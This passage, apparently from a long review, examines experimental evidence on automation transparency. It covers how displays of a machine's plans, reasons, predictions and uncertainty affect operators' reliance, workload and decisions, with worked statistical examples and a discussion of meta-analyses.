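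What counts as an exception also depends on the operator. A long hover that is routine for the drone may baffle a new supervisor. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked what explanations people would want from a robot that does daily kitchen cleaning. People wanted explanations when the robot surprised them, and preferred short ones that gave the intention behind the confusing action and the circumstances that influenced the decision.

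Wang and colleagues used these findings to propose two algorithms, one to identify actions likely to surprise the user and one to compose the explanation. The likelihood of surprise is a better test for sending a message than whether the machine has registered a fault. But the study measured what people wanted, which can differ from what helps them. A supervisor may also not be surprised when they should be, for example when a drone finishes its search far too quickly.

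### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

The best evidence on where to put information comes from nuclear power. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments in which licensed operating crews ran a simulation of a whole nuclear plant. By contrast, 12 of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people without expertise in the task.

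The first two experiments dealt with automation that works on individual parts of the plant. It was of five kinds:

- Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe in the plant's current state.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within its normal operating values.
- Protections keep it within the values that safety requires.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

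Automation like this is easy to overlook. An operator who sees a valve close may not know whether a colleague, a controller or a protection closed it. The transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the component it affected. Crews also had separate displays for monitoring controllers and programs in detail, and received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

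Crews with this information responded faster to both minor and major disturbances. They detected more deviations in the plant's processes, such as alarms, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated their tasks as less complex, even though they had more information to take in.

Operators reported better situation awareness only in the second experiment, when spoken messages gave the cause of an equipment failure as well as what had failed. The messages in the first experiment did not give the cause. However, the questionnaire asked operators to rate their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that it may measure confidence more than awareness itself.

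In the third experiment, software took over the whole plant and carried out the procedures for starting it up from cold. All the crews could work out what the software was doing from the plant's readings. In the transparent condition, crews also had two separate displays showing the current step, any alerts, the actions still to come, and the software's past and present activity.

| Measure | Experiments 1 and 2: automation of components | Experiment 3: automation of the whole plant |
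|---|---|---|
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of deviations | Better | Worse |
| Achievement of goals | Better | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better only in experiment 2 | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

Operators with the separate displays also checked the plant's readings less often. The displays may have drawn their eyes away from the plant. A display of the software's activity may show every step proceeding normally while a pump overheats. The students in Patel and colleagues' study similarly found robots' status easier to understand when it was shown on the robots themselves than in panels at the edge of the screen.

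These experiments don't show that designers should always build information into the working displays, because the first two also included some separate displays and the third changed the kind of automation as well as the layout. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to help with automated components, but that designers should be cautious about assuming it helps with software that acts as an agent.

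The crews' lack of experience may also explain the result. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), describes a 2009 simulator study that appears to be the third experiment. The software brought the plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators had never worked with automation that actively controlled a whole plant. The study also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, which makes an effect of transparency harder to detect.

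The software in the 2009 study also did the basic monitoring for deviations when the plant was running normally. Operators who could see it working may have left that job to it, which would explain their poorer detection. Operators may also have been confused too rarely for the displays to help much. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and identified 17 probable cases, but they did not find the drop in performance they expected from such high automation.

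To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test both kinds of automation with both layouts, using crews who had practised with every combination. Until then, the experiments give good support for showing automatic activity beside the component it affects. The evidence against separate displays is weaker, but a designer who wants to add one should still test whether operators stop looking at everything else.

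This matters for the search-and-rescue drones because they are more like the plant-wide software than a valve controller. A designer could still use the layout from the first two experiments by putting each drone's current action next to its symbol on the map, where the supervisor is already looking.

### Leaving the operator out of it

If messages take much attention, designers might choose to send none. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, consider both options for nuclear plants. Designers can keep operators informed about the automation, or let fail-safe automation run invisibly and free operators for other work.

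The second option already works for many small functions. For example, a supervisor gains nothing from a report each time the drone adjusts a propeller to stay level. But the option depends on the automation being fail-safe, meaning that any failure leaves the system in a safe state.

Skraaning and colleagues use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of what can happen when operators aren't told about an automatic function. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to data from a sensor. Emails between its developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately designed it to be invisible to pilots. Boeing also left it out of the pilots' manual. When faulty sensor data triggered MCAS, the crews had not learned that it existed through either of Lyons's routes, training or displays.

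The F-16's collision avoidance system also moves the controls without the pilot's permission, but pilots know that it exists and what it is for. Training should cover any function that can override the operator, even if that function rarely needs to be shown on the screen.

### Text, graphics and speech

Text can express a reason precisely, but it takes time to read. In Guznov and colleagues' experiment with a ground robot, participants who received longer messages reported a higher workload, mainly on the question about physical effort. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, Guznov's team thought the extra reading might have felt like physical work.

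Graphics are better than text for showing places and movements. An operator can locate drone 3 faster from a dot on a map than from the words "400 metres north-east of the bridge", and a dotted line can show where it is going. Lyons suggested that displays combine information by place and time, which graphics do well. Reasons are harder to draw. An arrow can show that the drone is turning back, but not that a low battery is the reason.

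Symbols also take effort to interpret. In one experiment with the simulated robot mule, people's eyes rested longer on the display as it gained symbols for the robot's motives, predictions and uncertainty. But a display that used icons, colours and short text to explain plans for several unmanned vehicles did not measurably increase workload. These results suggest that the design of the graphics matters more than the choice of graphics over text.

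Few experiments have compared the forms directly, and in those that come close, no form was clearly best. Drawings and text both helped the drone operators in Ting Chen's study, as did visual and spoken feedback for the people steering the robot arm in Belsare and colleagues' study.

Speech lets operators keep their eyes on the video, but they can't skim speech as they can text. At 150 words a minute, a spoken 15-word sentence takes six seconds, and messages from four drones can't usefully play at once. Spoken messages also don't stay available, so an operator who was talking on the radio may miss one entirely. Speech therefore suits short, urgent warnings, with the text on screen for anyone who needs to check it.

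Atkinson, Stensrud and McSorley studied spoken reports from autonomous teammates, an approach meant for simulated training for crews such as those on the US Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft. They tested three levels of transparency with 45 people. The level affected workload, but not performance or situation awareness. People communicated by voice throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether speech works better than text.

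The form of a message can also affect trust, even when its content stays the same. Lyons cites research in which people trusted an automated aid more and performed better when its manner was patient rather than impatient. He also cites a study in which adding a face to a medical decision aid affected both trust and the accuracy of decisions. If a face raises trust equally in good and bad advice, it does not improve calibration, so designers should test trust and calibration separately.

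### Explanations on request

Letting operators ask for details seems an obvious way to avoid overloading them. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing Army pilots how the automation works only on demand or in selected phases of flight. Their contradictory results support this advice only weakly, but the idea does not depend on their study.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested adaptable transparency with people who used automated advice to control uninhabited vehicles. Some conditions fixed transparency at a low or high level, and in another, participants chose the level. More transparency usually helps people use automated advice more accurately, but it can also bias them towards agreeing with the advice. The researchers had reason to expect choice to help, because people who choose to see more information might value it more and use it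 better.

Tatasciore and colleagues found that people were more accurate with greater transparency, but no more accurate when they could choose the level than when it was fixed.

One possible reason is that people have to suspect a problem before they ask about it. If a drone is searching the wrong valley but its flight path looks normal, the supervisor has no reason to open the explanation. Asking also takes effort, so a busy operator may put it off.

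Reducing how much people have to read could still be worthwhile even if their accuracy stayed the same. Suppose each exception in the invented drone example produces an alert that takes three seconds to read, and the supervisor opens the 15-second explanation for one alert in three. The average message takes 8 seconds. With 16 alerts in 10 minutes, including false ones, reading takes 21% of the supervisor's time instead of 40%.

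This saves time only if the supervisor opens the right third, so the alert itself has to include whatever the supervisor needs to decide whether to ask for more. For example, "Drone 2 changed route, now crossing an area it has no map for" helps with that decision and takes perhaps two seconds longer to read than "Drone 2 changed route", which doesn't help.

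## Experiments that add information step by step

Most experiments on transparency compare several displays for the same machine. The simplest display shows only the machine's plan or current action. The next adds the reasons for that plan or action, and more detailed displays add predictions or uncertainty. People use these displays to judge the machine's advice or to keep track of what it is doing, and the researchers attribute any difference in performance to the added information.

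The simplest display for the search-and-rescue drone might read "Search the north valley next". A fuller one might add "Footprints lead that way", and the fullest might also add "Likely to finish before dark unless the wind rises".

Each display includes everything in the simpler ones, so this design can't show whether an addition would help by itself. The best-known experiments also base their steps on SAT, so they test Lyons's scheme only indirectly.

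### Scoring reliance

Suppose a drone makes 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong, and a supervisor judges them using three different displays.

| Display | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 63 | 18 | 12 | 75 |
| Useful | 63 | 6 | 24 | 87 |
| Merely persuasive | 68 | 26 | 4 | 72 |

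Accepting right advice is a hit, and rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection. With the bare display, the supervisor's hit rate is 90% (63 of 70) and the correct rejection rate is 40% (12 of 30). The useful display leaves the hit rate unchanged but doubles the correct rejection rate to 80%. With the persuasive display, the supervisor accepts 94 recommendations, compared with 81 for the bare display, but makes three more mistakes. A researcher who measured only acceptance would rank the three displays in the reverse order of how many correct decisions the supervisor makes with them.

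Counting correct decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are. With the persuasive display, the supervisor rejects 5 fewer right recommendations than with the bare display but accepts 8 more wrong ones. The persuasive display is therefore better only if rejecting a right recommendation does more than 1.6 times (8 ÷ 5) as much harm as accepting a wrong one. That may be true when the drone proposes a closer look at a possible casualty, because an unnecessary look takes a few minutes and a missed casualty may die. It is unlikely to be true when the drone proposes flying through a narrow gap between power lines.

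Researchers often convert the two rates into the sensitivity and bias of signal detection theory, which the Canadian team used in its rifle experiment. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that people accept,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A more negative c means they are more inclined to agree with the machine. The bare display has a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77. The useful display raises d′ to 2.12, while the persuasive one lowers it to 0.79 and moves c to −1.51.

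### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

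Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, both as text and as a wheel-shaped diagram with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The third added information about uncertainty, using statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" and making the affected wedges and vehicle icons see-through.

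The table gives the results as Bhaskara reports them, with the figures for the basic display worked out from the improvements.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Five of the eight recommendations were right, so these rates mean that participants decided correctly in about 68%, 80% and 86% of missions. Participants with the basic display did only slightly better than someone who accepted every recommendation, who would have been correct in 62.5% of missions.

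The displays worked much like the useful one in the invented example. Adding reasons improved both rates, and also showing uncertainty then helped people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Workload and response time did not rise with transparency, although participants had more to read.

The result has two limits. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so the correct rejection rates depend on a small number of decisions per person. The information supporting the agent's advice was also always accurate, even when the advice was wrong, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a machine gives a false reason.

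*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used the same three steps in a task where people defended a base with a team of different unmanned vehicles. With the more transparent displays, people performed better and calibrated their trust better, and their perceived workload did not rise significantly. But they took longer to respond, probably because they had more information to process.

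The two experiments agree that the extra information helps, but not on how much it slows operators down. A designer should probably assume some delay, since it would be surprising if people could always use extra information without taking time to process it. A few more seconds could matter a great deal when a drone is approaching a cliff, though they hardly matter when a supervisor is choosing tomorrow's search area.

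### Following what a robot is doing

In *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (2016), Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues studied people who watched the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot mule, travel along a route with obstacles. Participants looked out for target objects at the same time. The robot made no recommendations to accept or reject, so the researchers could not measure hits or correct rejections. Instead, they paused the simulation when the robot met an obstacle and asked participants about its status, the reasons for its actions and its predicted outcome.

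The most basic of the four displays showed the robot's location, status and resources, and the second added an icon for its reasoning. The third used one to three red blocks to show how many resources the robot's action would use. The fourth made some of the blocks half-transparent to show uncertainty. For example, one solid block beside one half-transparent block meant that resource use would be at least low and might be moderate.

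Bhaskara reports that people knew the robot's status about equally well with all four displays. They understood its reasoning better when the display included predictions than when it stopped at reasons, and they anticipated outcomes better with predictions than with either simpler display. People whose display also showed uncertainty did not score significantly higher than people with any of the other displays. Trust followed the same pattern, while workload did not differ.

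The result for understanding doesn't fit well with SAT, in which reasons (level 2) should support comprehension and predictions (level 3) should support anticipation. In this experiment, predictions helped with both, possibly because a consequence makes a reason easier to understand. On its own, an icon meaning "save fuel" does little to explain why a robot is taking a long detour, but it makes sense next to three red blocks for the direct route.

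A later experiment on the same robot, *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), again found that transparency affected situation awareness and trust but not workload. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports that trust did not rise further when a display added information about uncertainty.

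These experiments are good evidence that predictions help people follow what a robot is doing. They provide much less evidence about reliance, because nobody had to decide whether to stop the robot. A supervisor could answer every question about a drone correctly and still wait too long to call it back.

### When one more line undid the benefit

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that adding even a very small amount of information can do harm. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. Over three missions, a software agent called RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes, of which six were wrong. Participants also had to spot threats on the vehicles' cameras and answer questions from their commanders.

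Icons on a map marked possible dangers along the convoy's route, and messages from command confirmed some of them and reported that others had cleared. If RoboLeader proposed a detour after command had reported that a danger was gone, the right decision was to reject the detour. Everyone received the information needed to make that decision, whatever RoboLeader displayed.

In the first experiment, three groups of 20 people each used a different display. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog. The third saw the recommendation, the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the report. A second experiment repeated this comparison with 60 other people but gave everyone more information about the surroundings.

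| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Experiment 1: trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Experiment 2: correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

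In the first experiment, giving the reason cut the number of wrong recommendations people accepted by about two-thirds. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong recommendations, six had seen no reasons. A reason such as "dense fog" probably helped because people could use it to see which messages from command to compare with the advice.

Adding the time of the report then removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the time was ambiguous. A participant who read that a report was four hours old had to judge whether that was too old, and may have deferred to RoboLeader instead. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how ambiguous participants found the message. The time might also have made the advice look better supported than it was.

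Trust was lowest in the group that rejected the most wrong advice and highest in the group that saw the time of the report, a statistically significant difference. If the researchers had judged the displays by trust alone, they would have recommended showing the time of the report.

Awareness was an equally poor indicator. People who also saw the time of the report noticed more of the convoy's surroundings than people who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that the first group noticed more because they neglected the choice of route.

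In the second experiment, the map also showed events on the proposed detour. RoboLeader's reasons were much longer, listing the events on both routes and how heavily it had weighed each one. This time, the displays did not significantly change how much wrong advice people accepted. Even people who saw no reasons accepted only one wrong recommendation in six, which left little room for improvement.

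But the extra information about the surroundings also seems to have made people more willing to overrule RoboLeader whether it was right or wrong. Based on the averages, people in the second experiment rejected between three and four of the 12 correct recommendations, compared with about one in the first. The comparison is loose because different people took part in each experiment. With only 20 people per display, either experiment could also have missed effects of moderate size.

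### Accepting more good advice without catching more bad advice

A group at the University of Western Australia has run several experiments in which people choose between two uninhabited vehicles with the help of an automated aid. These are larger than the convoy experiments and give people many more wrong recommendations to catch.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), about 190 people used a more or a less reliable aid, with medium or high transparency. Hit rates averaged 94% with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency. High transparency also protected against disuse: with medium transparency, people rejected correct advice more often when the aid was less reliable, but with high transparency they did not.

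Transparency did not protect people against misuse, since it had no significant overall effect on the correct rejection rate. Among people with the fuller display, those whose aid was more reliable caught a smaller share of its mistakes. They may have seen it succeed so often that they stopped examining its reasons closely.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found a similar pattern with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. For each mission, the students compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. They had to consider how important each quality was, as well as conditions such as rain. The aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time.

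The simpler display showed how much weight the aid gave each quality. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each quality, along with a bar graph of how it had adjusted each score for the conditions. This made the aid's mistakes visible. For instance, if it had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and if it had miscalculated the effect of rain, the graph showed the wrong number.

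Even so, the fuller display had no significant effect on how often students rejected wrong advice. It raised their hit rate, with a partial eta squared of 0.34. This statistic compares the variation due to the display with the variation left unexplained, and researchers usually call values above 0.14 large. The students also made correct decisions faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more.

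Their sensitivity, d′, improved as well, but d′ can rise when people accept more right advice without catching more of the aid's mistakes. Suppose people reject 70% of wrong advice with both displays (an invented figure), and their hit rate rises from 88% to 94%. Then d′ rises from 1.70 to 2.08. People would make fewer mistakes overall, but the new display would not help a supervisor who wants it to expose bad advice.

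One reason students missed errors that were on the screen may be that noticing an error did not tell them whether the advice was wrong. In 10% of the missions where the advice was right, the researchers had included errors too small to change the answer, so that students would not reject the advice whenever they saw a mistake. A student who spotted a wrong number still had to work out whether it changed which vehicle was better, and had at most 25 seconds for the whole decision.

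That may also explain why Mercado and colleagues found such a large improvement in correct rejections. Their agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, so a participant could see that its reasons did not fit a message from the commander, whereas the students had to check a calculation. If this explanation is right, showing a machine's reasons will help operators most when they have information the machine lacks, and least when they would have to redo its work.

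In the first of the newer experiments on adaptable transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 73 students 150 missions of the same kind. They chose the sample size to give a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between low and high transparency, a small to medium effect based on their earlier studies. The first convoy experiment was less sensitive, with an estimated 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect.

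Other recent work has moved away from adding information in a fixed order. Sheidlower and colleagues' 2026 study of kitchen robots, for example, varied its four kinds of information separately, so it could identify the robot's own estimate as the one that helped. If the estimate had always been shown last, the study could have found that the fullest display was best without revealing that the other three kinds of information did little.

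### Telling people how confident the machine is

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also tested whether it helps to know an aid's confidence in each recommendation. For 67 of the 131 students, the aid showed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%.

Overall, the labels had no effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but the students did respond to them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and took longer to decide. They had become more sceptical but no better at telling right advice from wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

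The researchers had expected low confidence to prompt students to study the bar graphs more carefully, so that confidence and transparency would help more together than separately. They found no sign of this, as the shift towards rejecting advice was much the same with either display.

Scepticism alone could not improve decisions, because accepting all of 100 recommendations with 60% confidence would give 60 correct decisions, while rejecting them all would give 40. The label could help only if it led people to identify which recommendations were wrong.

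Confidence information had worked better in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Some pilots rejected all of it, which would make them right 75% of the time. Pilots therefore didn't have to understand why confidence was low, as long as they knew that low-confidence advice was usually wrong.

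A drone's report that it is "somewhat confident" is therefore useful to its supervisor by itself only if it would change the best decision. If the drone is right 60% of the time when it is unsure, the supervisor should still follow its advice unless there is time to check the advice or a specific reason to doubt it.

A confidence label might be more useful to someone doing several tasks at once. The students had only one task and could examine every recommendation. In earlier studies where graded alarms improved performance, people also had a second task, so the grades may have helped them decide when to look up from it.

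### Why the findings on uncertainty disagree

Information about uncertainty helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject bad plans, but it brought no further benefit to people following the robot mule. The difference is probably due in part to their tasks. Someone choosing between two plans can respond to uncertainty about one by choosing the other, while someone who is only watching a robot can do nothing with the information except remember it.

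The studies also expressed uncertainty differently. A participant can check a statement like "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" against an intelligence report because it is about a specific condition, but "somewhat confident" gives them nothing to check. People also had to remember what the half-transparent blocks stood for, which may have made it harder to answer questions about the outcome the robot expected.

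Some displays also showed what the agent had assumed to deal with the uncertainty. Bhaskara gives an example from a 2016 study by Stowers and colleagues, in which the agent did not know how long a search would take: "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly." Stating the assumption seems particularly useful, because an operator who knows the man is hiding can see that it is wrong and reject the plan.

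People may nevertheless dislike being shown uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. When the display included uncertainty, performance rose but usability appeared to fall. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, also warn that showing uncertainty may reduce usability and trust. If the uncertainty is real and people decide better when they know about it, lower ratings are a poor reason to hide it.

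The difference between judging advice and monitoring a machine matters for more than uncertainty. Students in these experiments typically receive one recommendation at a time and must respond to it. Professionals more often watch a system that is already acting, as the crews in the nuclear simulator did, and decide whether to respond.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to professional work, in which 34 ships' navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite it as a reason for caution when operators have little time to decide.

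### Which of Lyons's four kinds the experiments tested

The analytical model has the most support. Adding reasons helped people choose better plans for unmanned vehicles and catch RoboLeader's mistakes when they knew little about the alternative route. The Australian experiments support the narrower claim that details of how an aid reached its advice help people accept correct advice.

The task model is harder to assess because even the simplest displays showed the machine's plan or status, so the experiments didn't test how well people would do without that information. Predicted outcomes helped people understand and anticipate the robot mule, which supports adding them, although Lyons did not list them separately.

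Environment information mostly appeared as part of a reason, as when RoboLeader proposed a detour because of fog. Mercado and colleagues' statement about fog and speed fits the environment model better, because it describes how conditions may limit a machine. But their display also marked uncertainty in its diagrams, so the improvement in correct rejections can't be credited to that kind of statement alone.

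None of these experiments varied the intentional model. To test its effect, researchers could tell half of their participants before the first mission that RoboLeader prioritizes avoiding danger over arriving on time. RoboLeader would then propose some detours that were safe but too slow for an urgent delivery. If the informed participants rejected more of those detours and still accepted the ones the convoy needed, that would be direct evidence that teaching operators a machine's rules in advance helps them.

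## What pooled evidence says about transparency as a design rule

Designers often have to choose what to show on an untested machine's screen, and one successful experiment with another machine gives them little guidance, so a general rule would help. Skraaning and Jamieson describe transparency as a long-held design principle under which the interface should directly show an automated system's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects. If the principle is sound, it should hold for search drones, control rooms and decision aids.

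Researchers who have combined many experiments disagree about whether transparency generally helps operators. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a promising trend towards better situation awareness and performance without added workload. In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens averaged the effects from a much larger set, 81 studies by one count, and found large benefits. But in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk on her 2023 doctoral thesis, Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle".

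### Counting improvements

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They kept 17 of 1,575 articles, each comparing more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They recorded whether situation awareness, workload and performance had improved, worsened or stayed the same in each one.

The results depended on the operator's job. In six studies, people judged a machine's proposals, and most of the studies that measured accuracy found that people judged more accurately when given more information, without a higher workload. In five studies, people supervised a machine and stepped in when necessary. These also tended to show a benefit, with the plant-wide nuclear automation as the main exception. In the remaining six studies, people only watched, and the results were unclear, partly because there was little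 performance to measure. A drone supervisor's job is most like the jobs in the second group.

Transparency is attractive because it might keep operators informed without giving up what automation saves them, which the reviewers call a "free lunch". An experiment can show this only if it measures awareness, workload and performance together, and only five of the 17 did. Three of those five had results that broadly fit the idea, if the third nuclear experiment is left out. The promising trend therefore comes mostly from studies that measured only some of these outcomes.

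Counting improvements also ignores their size and can hide a real effect. Suppose a display truly improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations, and 17 experiments test it with 30 people per display. These figures are invented, but the sample size is fairly typical. Because of chance, only about a third of the experiments would find a statistically significant difference. A reviewer would count roughly six improvements and 11 cases of no effect, and would probably call the evidence mixed. Averaging the same 17 results would give an estimate near 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.52, which is clear evidence of a benefit.

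Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted to make a more rigorous quantitative comparison but could not. Some of the studies reported full statistics, while others gave few or none.

The count can also make a display look better than it is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that transparency improved every outcome in its experiment, which is rare in this literature. A reviewer would record an improvement in accuracy, but the students accepted more right advice without rejecting significantly more wrong advice, so the result does not show that transparency reduces misuse.

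### Averaging the effects

Sargent, Walters and Wickens avoided the problem of counting by calculating average effect sizes. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports their averages for adding or increasing transparency, both overall and separately for routine work and automation failures.

| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | Automation failure |
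|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Effect sizes of this kind usually express a difference in standard deviations, with 0.2 counting as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. If this one does, the average person with a more transparent display makes fewer errors than about 84% of people with a less transparent one. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 paper on how people comply with automation, reports that Sargent and colleagues also found a medium-sized gain in speed and better situation awareness.

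The reduction in errors was less than half as large when the automation failed as it was during routine work, even though failures are when a supervisor is most needed. Dependence also rose most during failures. If people were following a machine that was wrong, that is misuse. The fall in errors suggests a more favorable explanation, but the two averages may come from different experiments, so it is hard to tell.

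Trust also rose by nearly twice as much as dependence. Short cites another meta-analysis, by Patton and Wickens, in which making automation more reliable also raised trust more than dependence. An experimenter who measures only trust is therefore likely to overestimate how much a display changes what people do.

A pooled average can be biased if the studies behind it are biased. In the invented example, an experiment with 30 people per display needs a measured effect of about 0.52 to reach significance. If journals published only the significant results, every published estimate would be at least that large, although the true effect is 0.4. Van de Merwe and colleagues left out technical reports and other work that was not peer reviewed, so their sample could be biased in the same way. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked her own data for this bias when she gave her talk.

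### What counts as one more piece of information

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Sargent and colleagues defined transparency broadly, to include the raw data behind a machine's advice, the machine's confidence in its own judgement and instruction about its algorithms. These can have very different effects. For example, students choosing between uninhabited vehicles gained from seeing how an aid had reached its advice but not from seeing how confident it was, so an average over both kinds of display does not describe the effect of either.

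To compare similar studies, Rajabiyazdi included only randomised experiments set in uncertain and vulnerable situations. She found 46, of which 30 measured task performance. She then sorted the comparisons by whether the display gained one, two, or more than two types of information.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from one analysis of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't show that transparency fails to help, because ten studies may be too few to detect a moderate benefit. She could not include some other experiments because they reported too little or were not comparable.

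Even the category "one type of information" is broad in Rajabiyazdi's scheme. It covers both adding a first item to a display that had none and adding a ninth to a display that had eight. The first item might tell a drone supervisor that the drone is returning to base, while the ninth might give the age of the wind forecast. There is little reason to expect both additions to have the same effect.

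The measured effect of transparency can depend heavily on which displays are compared. In the first convoy experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that proposed detours, adding the reason for a detour brought a large benefit, but then adding the time of the report did a large harm. Comparing only the simplest display with the fullest, which had both items, would show a small benefit in the same 60 people.

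Bhaskara describes a similar pattern in a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which participants planned routes for a simulated team of soldiers and a robot. Participants used less fuel when the display explained its routes than when it showed only the routes. But when the display also predicted how each route would affect resources, they used more fuel than with the explanation alone. Bhaskara concludes from a review of five studies that reasons tended to help, but further additions did not reliably help more. A pooled average that treats every addition as more of the same thing would miss this difference.

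### The average system and the next one

Even if transparency helps on average, a designer still needs to know whether it will help with the next machine. Rajabiyazdi asked this too, using a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. The model weights each study's measured effect y<sub>i</sub> by

w<sub>i</sub> = 1 ÷ (v<sub>i</sub> + τ²),

where v<sub>i</sub> is the uncertainty (variance) due to that study's limited sample and τ² is the variance of the true effects. The average effect is

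M = Σw<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σw<sub>i</sub>, with a standard error of SE = 1 ÷ √Σw<sub>i</sub>.

The width of a confidence interval for the average effect depends on the standard error (SE), which shrinks as studies accumulate. A prediction interval estimates where the true effect for a new, comparable system is likely to fall. Its width depends on √(τ² + SE²), where τ² is the variance in true effects between systems, so it stays wide if systems differ, however many studies there are.

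Suppose the average effect is 0.25, true effects vary between systems with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each study has a sampling variance of 0.07. With these invented figures, the 95% intervals are:

| Number of studies | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for the next system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.55 | −0.74 to 1.24 |
| 80 | 0.14 to 0.36 | −0.55 to 1.05 |

Eighty studies are enough to conclude that transparency helps on average, while ten with the same average effect are not. But the extra studies hardly help the designer of the next system, because if true effects follow a bell curve, transparency would make performance worse in about 27% of systems.

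This could explain much of the disagreement between Rajabiyazdi's results and those of Sargent and colleagues, whose averages came from far more material. It can't explain all of it, because they also defined transparency differently and pooled different outcomes. Short gives the averages from Sargent and colleagues without intervals, so readers can't judge how widely the effect varied.

Short's own experiments are a good example of a new system departing from the average. In the first, 208 people used a snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if more than six inches fell. The forecast was right 70% or 90% of the time and came with or without the raw data behind it. In the second, with 163 people, the forecast's errors came from miscalculation instead of unpredictable weather, so the raw data could expose them.

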